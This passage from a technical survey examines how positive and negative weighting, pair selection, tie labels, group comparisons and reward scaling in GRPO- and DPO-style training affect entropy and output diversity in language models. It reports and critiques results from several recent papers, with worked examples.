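Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, drawing eight new responses per problem. One version learned only from correct responses, each with a weight of +1. Another learned only from wrong responses, each with a weight of −1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts:

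| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Positive-only training improved results on the first attempt, but on MATH it did worse than the untrained model when given four or more attempts. Negative-only training improved the first attempt about as much without this drawback. Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives correct responses a weight of +0.1 and wrong ones a weight of −1, had the best overall balance.

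The policy's entropy followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly with positive-only training, stayed close to its starting level with negative-only training, and fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO.

The MATH results are good evidence that positive-only training narrows the range of problems a model can solve with many attempts. The case for negative-only training over GRPO is weaker. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single problem. PPO and GRPO also used a small KL penalty, which the one-sided versions lacked. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. Negative-only training solved 94.0% of MATH problems in one attempt and 98.0% in 64, while GRPO solved 93.9% and 98.2%. Positive-only training didn't improve this model and made it worse at solving MATH problems in repeated attempts.

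Two other studies from late 2025 support the link between positive weights and falling entropy. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with only positive or only negative responses in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers). Entropy collapsed rapidly in the positive-only run and stayed high in the negative-only run. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and identified tokens with positive weights as the main cause of entropy collapse. They controlled entropy by changing the weight on those tokens, while keeping accuracy competitive.

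### Likely and unlikely tokens

The effect of a weight also depends on how likely the sampled token already was. A positive weight raises the sampled token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. A negative weight does the reverse.

Suppose a bear story has reached the words "the seal", and the policy gives the next word a 60% chance of being "swam", 30% of being "stayed" and 10% of being "sang". The table shows the result of one fairly large training step:

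| Training step | "swam" | "stayed" | "sang" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Reward "swam" | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Reward "sang" | 52% | 30% | 18% | 1.01 |
| Penalise "swam" | 52% | 37% | 11% | 0.95 |
| Penalise "sang" | 66% | 29% | 5% | 0.78 |

Rewarding a likely word or penalising an unlikely one concentrates the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely word or penalising a likely one spreads it out. Hao and colleagues derive this pattern for GRPO and confirm it by intervening on each kind of token separately. In their formula, a word counts as likely if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the next token. This threshold is about 41% in the example.

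A policy mostly samples tokens to which it assigns high probability. Hao and colleagues say this is why reducing the weight on all correct responses helps preserve entropy, since the reduction mainly weakens the rewards for tokens that were already likely.

Jin and colleagues ran a further test by changing GRPO's clipping limits. Clipping stops a token from contributing to an update once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction, usually 20%. When they allowed rises of up to 28%, unlikely tokens in good responses could gain more, and entropy no longer collapsed. When they allowed falls of up to 28%, unlikely tokens in bad responses could lose more, and entropy collapsed further than in any other setting they tried. More weight on bad responses can therefore reduce entropy if that weight falls on tokens that are already unlikely.

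### Weight ratios in open-ended answers

Medical questions often have many acceptable answers, so there is no simple division into right and wrong. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, treat a response as positive if its reward is at least the group's average and as negative otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B with different weights on the two kinds of response. The table shows the results on RJUA, one of their two medical datasets. Rouge-L measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer, and the reranker score measures how relevant the response is to that answer:

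| Positive weight | Negative weight | Rouge-L | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.940 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.958 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.903 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.971 |

Giving negative responses five times the weight of positive ones produced the best results. As in mathematics, larger positive weights lowered entropy, and a positive weight of 5 made it collapse almost completely. Larger negative weights kept entropy higher, but a negative weight of 5 made the later stages of training unstable.

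The exact ratio is less certain than the direction. Two runs with the same 5:1 ratio in favour of positive responses scored 0.302 and 0.274 on Rouge-L. A positive weight of 0.05 did worse than both 0.1 and zero, which is hard to explain unless the results are noisy. Zeng and colleagues also report two Rouge-L scores for GRPO on this dataset, 0.301 and 0.312.

They conclude that negative responses increase diversity, but Rouge-L and the reranker don't measure diversity. Both compare a response with a reference answer, so a model that always gave the reference answer would score perfectly. Both were also part of the training reward. On the second dataset, a judge model that assessed the reasoning gave positive-only training a much higher score than negative-only training, 0.783 against 0.544. On RJUA, the gap was only 0.738 to 0.702.

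### Predicting entropy from the net weight

Token probabilities alone don't fully explain why positive-only and negative-only training differ. The probabilities of correct and wrong responses add up to one, so raising the total for correct responses lowers the total for wrong ones by the same amount. With unlimited fresh samples and weights of +1 or −1, both kinds of training would produce the same average update. The difference must therefore come from other parts of training, such as limited samples, clipping or the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters.

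Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that the optimiser is responsible. In their explanation, every response with a positive weight slightly pushes down the tokens that no response in the batch contains, and every response with a negative weight pushes them up. If the weights in a group add up to zero, the pushes cancel. Otherwise, all the unsampled tokens move in the same direction.

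Under simple gradient descent, the net weight hardly affects unlikely tokens, because the push on each token is proportional to its probability. But most developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so a very small push that always points the same way can move a parameter about as far as a large one. When the net weight is negative, Adam gradually raises the probabilities of the whole tail of unlikely tokens, which increases entropy, and when it is positive, Adam lowers them.

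For the group with two correct responses out of eight, the net weights and predictions are:

| Scheme | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Net weight | Predicted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | Slow decline, stable training |
| Positive only | +1 | 0 | +2 | Collapse |
| Negative only | 0 | −1 | −6 | Rise, then drift in long runs |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | +0.1 | −1 | −5.8 | Rise, then drift in long runs |
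| Centred rewards, negatives doubled | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.5 | Rise, then drift as early gains fade |
| Centred rewards, negatives halved | +0.75 | −0.125 | +0.75 | Collapse |

The last two rows use rewards minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation, as in the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO. For Weighted-REINFORCE, the net weight stays negative until about 91% of the responses are correct.

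Decugis and colleagues prove the result only for a simplified form of Adam, and it predicts whether entropy rises or falls but not by how much. Their measurements fit the explanation well. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming problems, a strong bias towards failures concentrated about 97% of the change in the output layer, which computes the token scores. Under balanced weights, that layer accounted for less than 10%. In the main direction of change under biased weights, over 99.9% of the vocabulary moved the same way, including Thai and Arabic text of little use for writing programs.

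This kind of entropy is not very useful. On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, the model trained with doubled negative weights solved 60.5% of problems within 100 attempts, compared with 62.5% under Dr. GRPO. On single attempts it solved 35.7%, compared with 37.4%, a gap within the margin of error. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training noticeably reduced performance after hundreds of updates. They didn't see this decline with Weighted-REINFORCE, even though its net weight is nearly as negative, so either the small positive weight helps more than the theory suggests or their runs were too short to show it.

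Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with balanced weights and weighting failures more heavily only if entropy collapses. Their method, FADE, does this automatically and reached 68.2% in 100 attempts. But FADE also shifts weight between easy and hard problems, and a fixed weighting that favours harder problems reached 66.0% while keeping good and bad responses balanced. Much of the improvement over Dr. GRPO may therefore have little to do with the balance between good and bad responses. Zeng and colleagues also adjust this balance during training, by reducing the weight on good responses as entropy falls.

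### Entropy and different answers

Most of these studies track token entropy, which can stay high even when a model's whole responses are alike. It can also be low when the responses differ, because a few early choices can lead to different responses even if each token is fairly predictable.

Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between entropy and response diversity during training. Decugis and colleagues found the opposite across their weighting schemes, with higher entropy accompanying lower output diversity. The results may differ because the two studies changed entropy in different ways. Jin and colleagues mainly varied clipping and an added reward for entropy, whereas some of the schemes in the other study raised entropy by making unlikely tokens more probable.

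Zhu and colleagues combined entropy with pass@k but didn't count different solutions. Hao and colleagues reported entropy as the measure for their positive-only and negative-only runs.

Entropy is also an unreliable guide to performance. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, its rank correlation with success in 64 attempts ranged from 0.59 on one mathematics benchmark to −0.32 on a test of following instructions. When they kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed.

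### Pushing down responses in fixed data

GRPO penalises responses the policy has recently written. DPO often trains on stored pairs written by another model or an earlier version of the policy. Pushing down the bad responses in these stored pairs can concentrate the policy's output on fewer responses.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on such data makes even the preferred responses less likely. Suppose a stored rejected version of the bear story contains "sang", and training repeats the penalty from the earlier table ten times. The probability of "sang" is below 1% after four steps, but the remaining steps keep shifting probability to the most likely word, "swam", which ends at 98%. "Stayed" falls from 30% to 2%, although nobody judged it bad.

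DPO also pushes up the preferred story. However, once the two stories differ, the model predicts their next words in different contexts, so the upward push doesn't directly cancel the downward one. The preferred story can also lose probability, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two stories. For example, with β set to 0.1, if the preferred story's probability halves and the rejected story's falls to a hundredth of its original value, the loss still drops from 0.693 to 0.517.

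*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the squeezing effect to repetitive text and to falling probabilities for both responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the problem to rejected responses that the model is already unlikely to produce. DPO's updates shrink as the model learns to rank a pair correctly, but the paper finds that this often doesn't limit the downward push on these responses enough.

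The lost probability can also go to a response with the opposite meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies likelihood displacement, the fall in a preferred response's probability during DPO. In one case, training a model to refuse unsafe requests moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. This tends to happen when the preferred and rejected responses are similar. If both are refusals, for example, lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. The paper introduces a score that compares the model's internal representations of the two responses, and removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the failure. This is primarily a safety problem, but it also shows that probability taken from one response doesn't necessarily spread over good alternatives.

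Rejected responses can be useful in DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward and downward parts of the DPO update and removes each at different points. It finds that the downward part restrains the upward part early in training and may help the model generalise better than supervised fine-tuning does.

### Why fresh and fixed data may differ

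Fresh data limits squeezing because training penalises only responses the policy has just written. Most tokens in a wrong answer were likely when the policy wrote it, so penalising them tends to spread probability out. If "sang" leads to bad stories, the policy will soon stop writing it, and the penalties will stop too. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a natural brake on negative-only training. A stored rejected story, however, gets the same penalty in every pass through the data, however unlikely it has become.

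Ren and Sutherland likewise use their analysis to explain why it helps to run DPO on the policy's own responses. But the studies of GRPO and DPO also differ in their tasks, losses and feedback, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data.

Jin and colleagues varied how fresh the data was within GRPO by making one, two or four updates on each batch of responses. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Reusing them amplified whichever change in entropy was already under way, so entropy fell faster under the usual clipping limits and rose faster with the higher limit on increases. Reuse also raised the reward on training problems but lowered the average success rate in 64 attempts on the test problems.

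## How can preference data be selected or weighted to keep diversity?

Developers can change what a model learns from DPO by changing the pairs of responses they train it on, without changing the loss. They usually sample several responses and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. This ignores how common each response already is, and it treats a tiny lead at the top as a clear win, which is one cause of collapse. Several methods choose or weight the pairs so that good but unusual responses also gain probability.

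### Diverse Preference Optimization

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and replace the rule for choosing pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of responses to a prompt and score each one with a reward model.
2. Set a threshold ρ, a percentage of the gap between the pool's highest and lowest scores. Responses within that distance of the top are candidates for the preferred response, and those within that distance of the bottom are candidates for the rejected one.
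3. Measure how unusual each candidate is.
4. Pair the most unusual high-scoring candidate with the least unusual low-scoring one, and train on the pair as in DPO.

They try three measures of rarity: the negative logarithm of the response's probability under the model, how seldom its words occur in the pool, and the opinion of another language model. Here is a pool of six very short bear stories, with rarity as a negative log-probability:

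| Story | Score | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| A: the seal comes home with the bear | 1.0 | 40 |
| B: the same plot in other words | 0.95 | 42 |
| C: the bear learns to swim and the seal stays behind | 0.8 | 65 |
| D: the two friends open a restaurant | 0.6 | 70 |
| E: the seal comes home, in flat prose | 0.3 | 38 |
| F: a garbled story | 0.1 | 90 |

The usual method pairs A with F. With ρ at 30%, the cut-offs lie 0.27 points from each end, so A, B and C are candidates for the preferred response, and E and F for the rejected one. DivPO picks C over E. The token example in the last section suggests that training on this pair tends to spread probability out, whereas training on A and F tends to concentrate it. DivPO picks B over F with ρ at 10%, and D over E with ρ at 50%, where every response is a candidate.

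The example also shows two weaknesses of DivPO. At 30%, the training pair excludes the garbled story, so training on it does nothing to discourage garbled text. Because the threshold depends on the range of scores, one terrible response can also lower it for the whole pool. If F had scored −2, every other story would have counted as good at 30%, and DivPO would have preferred D.

Lanchantin and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The reward checked only the format, so all valid answers tied and only rarity distinguished them. The researchers generated 10,000 people and measured the number of distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of the valid outputs. When each method trained on fresh responses, the average share was 8.5% for DPO and 54.1% for DivPO with word frequency. DivPO's share was more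 than six times DPO's, and the 45.6% increase reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points. Quality hardly suffered, as 99.8% of DivPO's outputs were valid and a separate reward model scored them as highly as the starting model's. This is an easy case, though, because one name is about as good as another.

The second task was to list five words that could be used in a story with a given title. Here the pools contained 100 responses, and a reward model judged quality. The table shows the results with probability as the measure of rarity. The second column counts the different words in 16 lists, and the last gives the share of comparisons won against the starting model:

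| Training | Different words | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.175 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.165 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.158 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 40% |

Raising the threshold steadily increases variety and lowers quality. The paper's headline result is for a 30% threshold, where DivPO used 75% more distinct words than DPO but had a win rate 16 points lower, although the abstract describes win rates as similar to those of standard methods. DivPO matched DPO's win rate only at a 10% threshold, where the gain in variety was 10%. Even that gain is uncertain, because DivPO at 1% should behave almost like DPO but produced 16% fewer distinct words.

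At 50%, DivPO had a higher average reward than the starting model but lost most comparisons with it. This is probably because lists without exactly five words got a reward of zero. If the starting model often broke this rule, its average would be low even though its valid lists were good.

In 16 keyword lists for the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" 11 times and "global" 10 times. The DivPO model used nearly twice as many distinct words, including "perspicacious", "maelstrom" and "ennui". Its lists got the same average reward, but some of the added variety is just unusual vocabulary, which a probability-based measure directly favours. Lanchantin and colleagues then had Llama write stories from the keywords. With ρ at 30%, the stories from DivPO's keywords contained 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, but got a slightly lower reward. The published samples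 for "The City of Lost Sounds" nearly all describe a city full of echoes and forgotten melodies, whichever method supplied the keywords.

Selecting for diversity can also change the length of responses. The total probability of a text falls with every token, so selecting for low probability favours long responses, while measures based on distinct n-grams favour short ones. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) filters preference data for diversity, quality and length together. Training on only 3,000 of these pairs made the outputs of Llama and Olmo 2 models more diverse on four creative tasks, and quality either improved or fell slightly.

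### Weighting pairs by deviation

DivPO discards most of the pool, whereas Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, weight each pair. They multiply the pair's DPO loss by the winning response's deviation, defined as that response's average embedding distance from the other responses to the same prompt. Before training, they adjust the deviations so that the smallest is zero and the total equals the number of responses.

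Suppose the four bear stories with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have average distances of 0.32, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40. Subtracting the minimum and rescaling gives the weights below. The last two columns compare the pushes at the start of training when the loss covers all six pairs:

| Story | Deviation weight | Push without weights | Push with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
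| Score 0.9 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.38 |
| Score 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.38 |
| Score 0.1 | 1.25 | −1.50 | −1.38 |

The second-best story now gets 86% of the upward push because it is the least typical. The worst story gets no upward push despite its high deviation, because it is never the preferred story in a pair. But if the best story had been the most typical, its weight would have been zero, and training would not have pushed it up at all.

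Chung and colleagues used stories that Reddit users wrote in response to shared prompts, and measured quality by other users' votes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using weights based on deviation in meaning, style or both, then generated four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. The Llama model trained with both kinds of deviation was nearly as diverse in meaning as the human stories and slightly less diverse in style. Its stories scored only slightly below the best results for GPT-4o on a reward model trained on the votes. Compared with ordinary DPO, quality fell in two of the six versions and held steady or rose in the others. The same weights also increased diversity with ORPO, a related loss that needs no reference model.

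These automatic results probably overstate the method's benefit, because the embedding models that set the training weights also measured the final diversity. Some of the diversity also came from the data, since ordinary DPO on the same stories, which many people wrote, produced more diverse outputs than GPT-4o.

Five of the authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries, so they could not judge style:

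| Comparison | More diverse set | Set with the best story |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation-weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| Deviation-weighted DPO against DPO | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

In the comparison with DPO, the difference in diversity was statistically significant but the difference in quality was not. Raters agreed very little about diversity in this comparison, with a score of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The question about quality favors varied sets, because a set whose stories differ more in quality is more likely to contain the best story even if average quality is the same.

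Deviation is only meaningful with at least three responses per prompt, and it works better with more. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most four, quality dropped, probably because a larger share of pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality, as did choosing better winning stories. Both fixes reduced diversity somewhat, but the outputs remained more diverse than those of DPO and DivPO. DivPO's outputs were only slightly more diverse than DPO's in most of these tests, but Chung and colleagues restricted DivPO to a small fixed set of human stories, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues had sampled 100 responses per prompt.

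*Creative Preference Optimization* describes a related method that adds novelty and surprise, as well as diversity, to the training signal. The paper reports outputs that are more novel, diverse and surprising than GPT-4o's.

These methods preserve only the differences that their measures detect. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines the emotional arcs of stories and their types of opening, which scores based on words or embeddings can miss. Diversity in both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve it. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data implicitly favours certain arcs and openings, and that training amplifies this. A bear story could then have an unusual plot and vocabulary but still start with the weather and end in a reconciliation, like all the others.

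### Allowing ties

Another approach is not to pick a winner when two responses are about equally good. Developers often discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. This avoids a false ordering but does not train the model to keep producing both responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pairs and labels them as ties.

They replace Bradley-Terry with older formulas that have three outcomes. In the one by Rao and Kupper, if d is the difference between the DPO scores of two responses, then with the setting that Chen and colleagues use

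P(first wins) = σ(d − ln 3),

P(tie) = 8 × σ(d − ln 3) × σ(−d − ln 3).

Two responses with equal scores tie half the time and each win a quarter of the time. If one scores two points higher, it wins 71% of the time and ties 25%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the outcome recorded in the data.

Training widens the score gap for a pair labelled as a win, as in DPO, and pulls it towards zero for a tie. If the two good bear stories start with equal scores, a tie label leaves them unchanged, whereas DPO would push one up and the other down by 0.5. If one story leads by two points because of other comparisons, the tie label pushes it down by 0.67 and the other up by the same amount. The second formula, by Davidson, has a similar but weaker effect.

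DPO scores responses relative to the reference model, so labeling the common and rare solutions to the geometry problem as a tie would preserve the 15 to 1 ratio between them. Tie labels therefore don't help a good response that was rare to begin with.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence, paired the best with the worst as a clear win, and labelled the two with the closest quality scores as a tie. Plain DPO produced worse outputs when these near-ties were added as ordinary wins, but the variants trained with tie labels avoided this loss. With or without tie labels, adding the near-ties kept the policy closer to the reference model in KL divergence, which does not measure diversity.

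The method needs no measure of diversity, but it needs a rule for what counts as a tie. If the rule is too generous, training will treat good and mediocre responses as equal. The method also protects only labelled pairs. The summaries had no tie labels, so Chen and colleagues used a model trained with DPO to find the closest pairs. Errors in that model could therefore affect which summaries counted as equal.

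### Comparing groups of responses

Some preferences make sense only for sets of responses. If a user asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 5, but a set of varied digits is better than a column of sevens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, therefore compare whole groups. Their version of DPO, called mDPO, replaces the score of each response with the average score of a group:

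loss = −log σ( average score of the better group − average score of the worse group ).

Suppose the better group has two bear stories in which the seal comes along and two in which it stays behind, while the seal comes along in all four stories in the worse group. The first ending appears in both groups, so part of its downward push cancels. At the start, the total push is −0.25 on that ending and +0.25 on the other, which moves the policy towards balance. But if stories with the same ending have the same score, the difference between the group averages is half the gap between the two endings' scores, and the loss keeps falling as this gap grows. With enough training, the policy could stop writing the first ending altogether, even though half of the better group has it.

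Wang and colleagues also test mIPO, which is based on identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap. This limits the overshoot, though nothing guarantees that the fixed gap is the one that produces balance. In an experiment on fiction, they built the better groups by asking a model for fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror, and the worse groups by asking an older model for stories without naming a genre. They measured how far the genres of the trained model's stories were from an even split, where zero means perfectly even:

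| Method | One response | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and mDPO | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.142 |
| IPO and mIPO | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.050 |

Comparing groups helped both methods, and mIPO gave the more even results. GPT-4o, as judge, also rated writing from the models trained on groups higher, so diversity did not visibly lower quality in this test.

The image experiment shows how much depends on the groups themselves. For 40 occupations, the better group contained one image for each combination of three races and two genders, and the worse group came from the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wang and colleagues then tested ten other occupations with the Simpson index, which is one minus the collision probability. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races:

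| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Imitating the balanced images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO | 0.353 | 0.516 |

Training the model only to imitate the balanced images achieved about 85% of mDPO's improvement. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning passes the diversity of its data on to the model.

Comparing groups of responses requires deciding in advance what should vary and in what proportions. A model trained on balanced genres may still write the same plot in five settings. Larger groups also use more memory and computing power. In a separate test on general instructions, comparing groups gave higher win rates when the preference labels were noisy, because averaging cancels some of the errors, but it had no advantage when the labels were accurate.

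### Keeping several successful action sequences

Diversity can also provide a backup for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a series of steps. An agent that has learned only one way to buy a laptop charger fails if that way is blocked. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a method for collecting alternatives with a loss that preserves them.

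One method starts from a successful attempt and returns to up to five points within it. At each point, a much larger expert model proposes up to three other actions and continues from each one to the end of the task. This produces several actions from the same situation, each labelled as leading to success or failure.

For a successful and a failed action, the loss is the same as in DPO. For two successful actions, training aims for fixed odds:

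target odds = (reference model's odds)^α.

If the reference model chooses one successful action nine times as often as another, α = 1 preserves that ratio, as a tie label would, and α = 0 makes the two equally likely. Ko and colleagues use α = 0.5, which reduces the ratio to 3 to 1. Soft Preference Learning flattens probabilities in the same way, but it also makes unlikely nonsense more probable, whereas this method flattens them only for actions that have led to success. Because the target is finite, the objective also does not reward pushing the probabilities of two good actions ever further apart.

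They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a navigation game, a puzzle game with changeable rules and a simulated online shop. Every method used the same collected actions. Coverage is the number of different successful action sequences divided by the number of attempts, after merging trivial variations such as turning in a full circle. The last column divides coverage by the success rate, as a rough measure of variety among the successes:

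| Training | Success rate | Coverage | Coverage / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DivPO, word frequency | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| DivPO, probability | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Ties, Rao-Kupper | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Ties, Davidson | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Direct Diversity Optimization was the only preference method to raise coverage above the fine-tuned model's. The last column suggests that it did so by succeeding more often, with successes about as varied as before, whereas DPO made successes more alike. Neither DivPO nor tie labels helped much, though DivPO had at most four actions to choose from at each point, far fewer than it was designed for.

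In Ko and colleagues' experiments, raising DPO's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased its coverage from 0.31 to 0.39 and lowered its success rate only from 0.68 to 0.67. This is a smaller trade-off than they suggest when they argue that a higher temperature can recover coverage only by sacrificing success. The clearer advantage of their method is its higher success rate.

They also tested whether variety helps the model recover from a changed action, by replacing one action in successful runs of the navigation game and letting the model continue. It still succeeded 75% of the time after training with Direct Diversity Optimization and 70% after DPO. With at most 120 runs per method, this gap could easily be due to chance.

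Too much flattening can make results worse. In the navigation game, α = 0 gave lower success and lower coverage than α = 0.5, so forcing all successful actions to be equally likely seems to have reduced accuracy without adding variety. The method can also count differences that hardly matter, such as two routes through the shop's pages to the same product. Its main practical requirement is an environment that can be reset to an earlier state so the agent can try something else. A simulated shop allows this, but a real agent can't take back an email or a payment.

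## How can reinforcement learning reward diversity as well as quality?

Reinforcement learning can correct a loss of diversity as it happens, because the policy writes several new responses to each prompt and a program can compare them. Some methods lower the reward for responses the policy already gives often, some reward responses that make the whole set more varied, and others reward the spread of the policy's probabilities. Most of these methods change only the reward or the weight that GRPO gives each response.

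### Why common answers gain more

Suppose two answers are equally good, and the policy gives one 90% of the time and the other 10%. If every good response gets the same weight, the common answer receives nine times as much total reinforcement, simply because it turns up nine times as often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* works out the consequences for a policy that has one adjustable score per answer. In the simplest kind of training, the score of answer i changes at the rate

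pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward),

where pᵢ is the answer's probability and rᵢ its reward.

The model solves the geometry problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 2% of the time. If all its mistakes count as a single wrong answer, the common method's score at first rises 15 times as fast as the rare one's, and by the time the policy is correct 99% of the time, the ratio between the methods has grown from 15:1 to about 200:1. The rare method's share has fallen from 2% to 0.5%, although it earned the full reward whenever the policy used it. The ideal policy under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 15:1, so this feedback loop helps explain why trained policies end up narrower than their targets.

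The paper goes too far in arguing that collapse is inevitable even when all outcomes are equally good. In that case every reward equals the average, and the rate above is zero. But chance can still cause collapse. In a small test in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026), GRPO started with equal probabilities for the correct answers and still collapsed to whichever one had happened to turn up more often. An answer that has become rare also has little chance to recover. At a probability of 0.5%, the rare geometry method appears in only 4% of groups of eight.

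### Dividing the reward by frequency

The remedy in *Expected Return* is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of the answer. The answers at 90% and 10% then receive the same total reinforcement. Training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, which for the four bear stories means 40%, 36%, 20% and 4%. Poor answers can still get most of the probability if there are many of them. If one excellent answer scores 1 and a thousand poor ones score 0.01 each, the poor ones together get 91%.

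The GRPO version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an answer's probability by its share of the group, and raises any share below a set minimum to that minimum. Suppose a group of eight contains five solutions by the common method, one by the rare method and two wrong ones. With a minimum of 0.2, the scaled rewards are 1.6 for each common solution, 5 for the rare one and 0 for each wrong one, and their average is 1.625. The rare solution gets a large positive weight, while the common ones get a slightly negative weight even though they are correct.

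The main language test was HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model has to find many different valid explanations for the same data. The table shows the share of all valid explanations that each trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 61% |

These are very large gains in coverage, but the main text gives no success rate for single answers, so it is unclear how quality was affected. The 44% is also the best result from 15 combinations of group size and minimum share. The others ranged from 18% to 42% with no consistent pattern, though all beat GRPO.

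In a second test, IPS-GRPO replaced the usual training algorithm in the drug-design method REINVENT. The number of unique molecules scoring above 0.8 rose from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on a harder one. The test did not include ordinary GRPO, so part of the gain may come from switching to GRPO itself.

### When no two answers are the same

Counting identical answers doesn't work for stories or images. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, therefore divide each reward by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

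scaled reward = rᵢ / ρᵢ, with ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp( −distance(i, j)² / 2h² ).

The sum covers the whole group, including the response itself, and distances are between embeddings. A response far from all others has a density ρ of 1 and keeps its full reward, while each of four near-copies has a density of about 4 and keeps about a quarter of its reward. The width h sets how close two responses must be to count as neighbours. If h is very small or very large, all densities are equal and the method has no effect.

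Shekhawat and colleagues first trained a policy to move around a square with four equal peaks of reward. GRPO always ended at the same peak, whereas their method, DARS-GRPO, spread its endpoints almost evenly over all four. The average reward was 6.96 with GRPO and 4.59 with DARS-GRPO. The goal entails some loss, since the highest possible reward is about 7.1 and a policy that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would average only about 3.5.

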